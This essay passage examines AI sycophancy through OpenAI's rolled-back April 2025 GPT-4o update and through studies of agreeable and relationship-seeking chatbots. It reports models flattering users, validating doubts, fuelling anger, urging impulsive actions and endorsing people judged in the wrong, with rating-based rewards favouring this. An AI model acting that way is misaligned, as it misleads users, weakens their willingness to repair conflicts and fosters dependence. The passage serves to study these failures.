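OpenAI used this kind of feedback in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By that Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

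OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the fuller second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

According to the second account, the update introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

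Before the release, offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

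The testers' unease is the only feeling that either account records directly. It conflicted with the users' approval, but the testers and the users were different people. The users may have enjoyed the replies that made the testers uneasy, so their approval may have matched their own feelings. To show that users' approval differed from their feelings, OpenAI would have needed to find users who gave a thumbs-up to replies that made them uncomfortable, and neither account describes measuring this.

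### Advice that users rate highly

Flattery can also change how people intend to treat others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

In the most realistic of three experiments that followed, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat some participants' behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and other participants' behaviour as unreasonable and unacceptable. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

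| Answer after the conversation | Effect of the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|
| How right they had been | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the chatbot again | +0.61 |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in conflicts adapted from posts on the forum. Agreeable advice had larger effects here on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Whether they thought the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to these judgements. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read agreeable advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical advice.

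The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not follow up to see whether people repaired their relationships.

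Even so, a preference model trained on these participants' quality ratings would learn to favour advice that made them less willing to repair a conflict. The ratings do not show why participants liked the advice. Being told that one is right is probably pleasant, but the questions listed in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) cover trust, quality, rightness and intentions, not how participants felt. Participants described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so some may have rated it highly because they thought its judgement was accurate, rather than because it made them feel good.

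### Liking, wanting and wellbeing

Ratings after a single conversation also cannot show how feelings change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 adults in the UK who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They steered a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, along a direction for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering strengths, so the model's manner ranged from cold and formal to that of a warm companion.

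Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. The researchers asked participants after each conversation how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was, and every week about attachment.

Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100. The difference in helpfulness was only 0.2 points and not significant. This result comes closer than those of the other studies to separating how raters felt about an AI from how they judged it. Raters would tend to choose the warmer AI if asked which was more engaging, but might have no preference if asked which was more helpful. Whether a preference model learns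 about the appeal of warmth could therefore depend on which question the developer asks.

The warmer versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people coming to like the colder versions more. The moderately relationship-seeking versions, rather than the warmest ones, were the most appealing and produced the most attachment.

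Attachment followed a different pattern from liking. Participants reported more sadness when their conversations with the warmer versions ended, by 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood by the AI. The warmer versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future, but four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychosocial health.

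In these results, early liking differed from later liking, and both differed from wanting and wellbeing. The results do not show that people approved of conversations they disliked at the time. A preference model that shared participants' first-session responses would favour the warmer AI by 11 points, accurately reflecting how engaging they found it that day. By the twentieth session, it would overstate the difference by 7 points.

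After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected over several weeks could detect the decline in liking that Kirk and colleagues found. Return rates could be misleading, because someone who wants the conversations more but enjoys them less may keep coming back.
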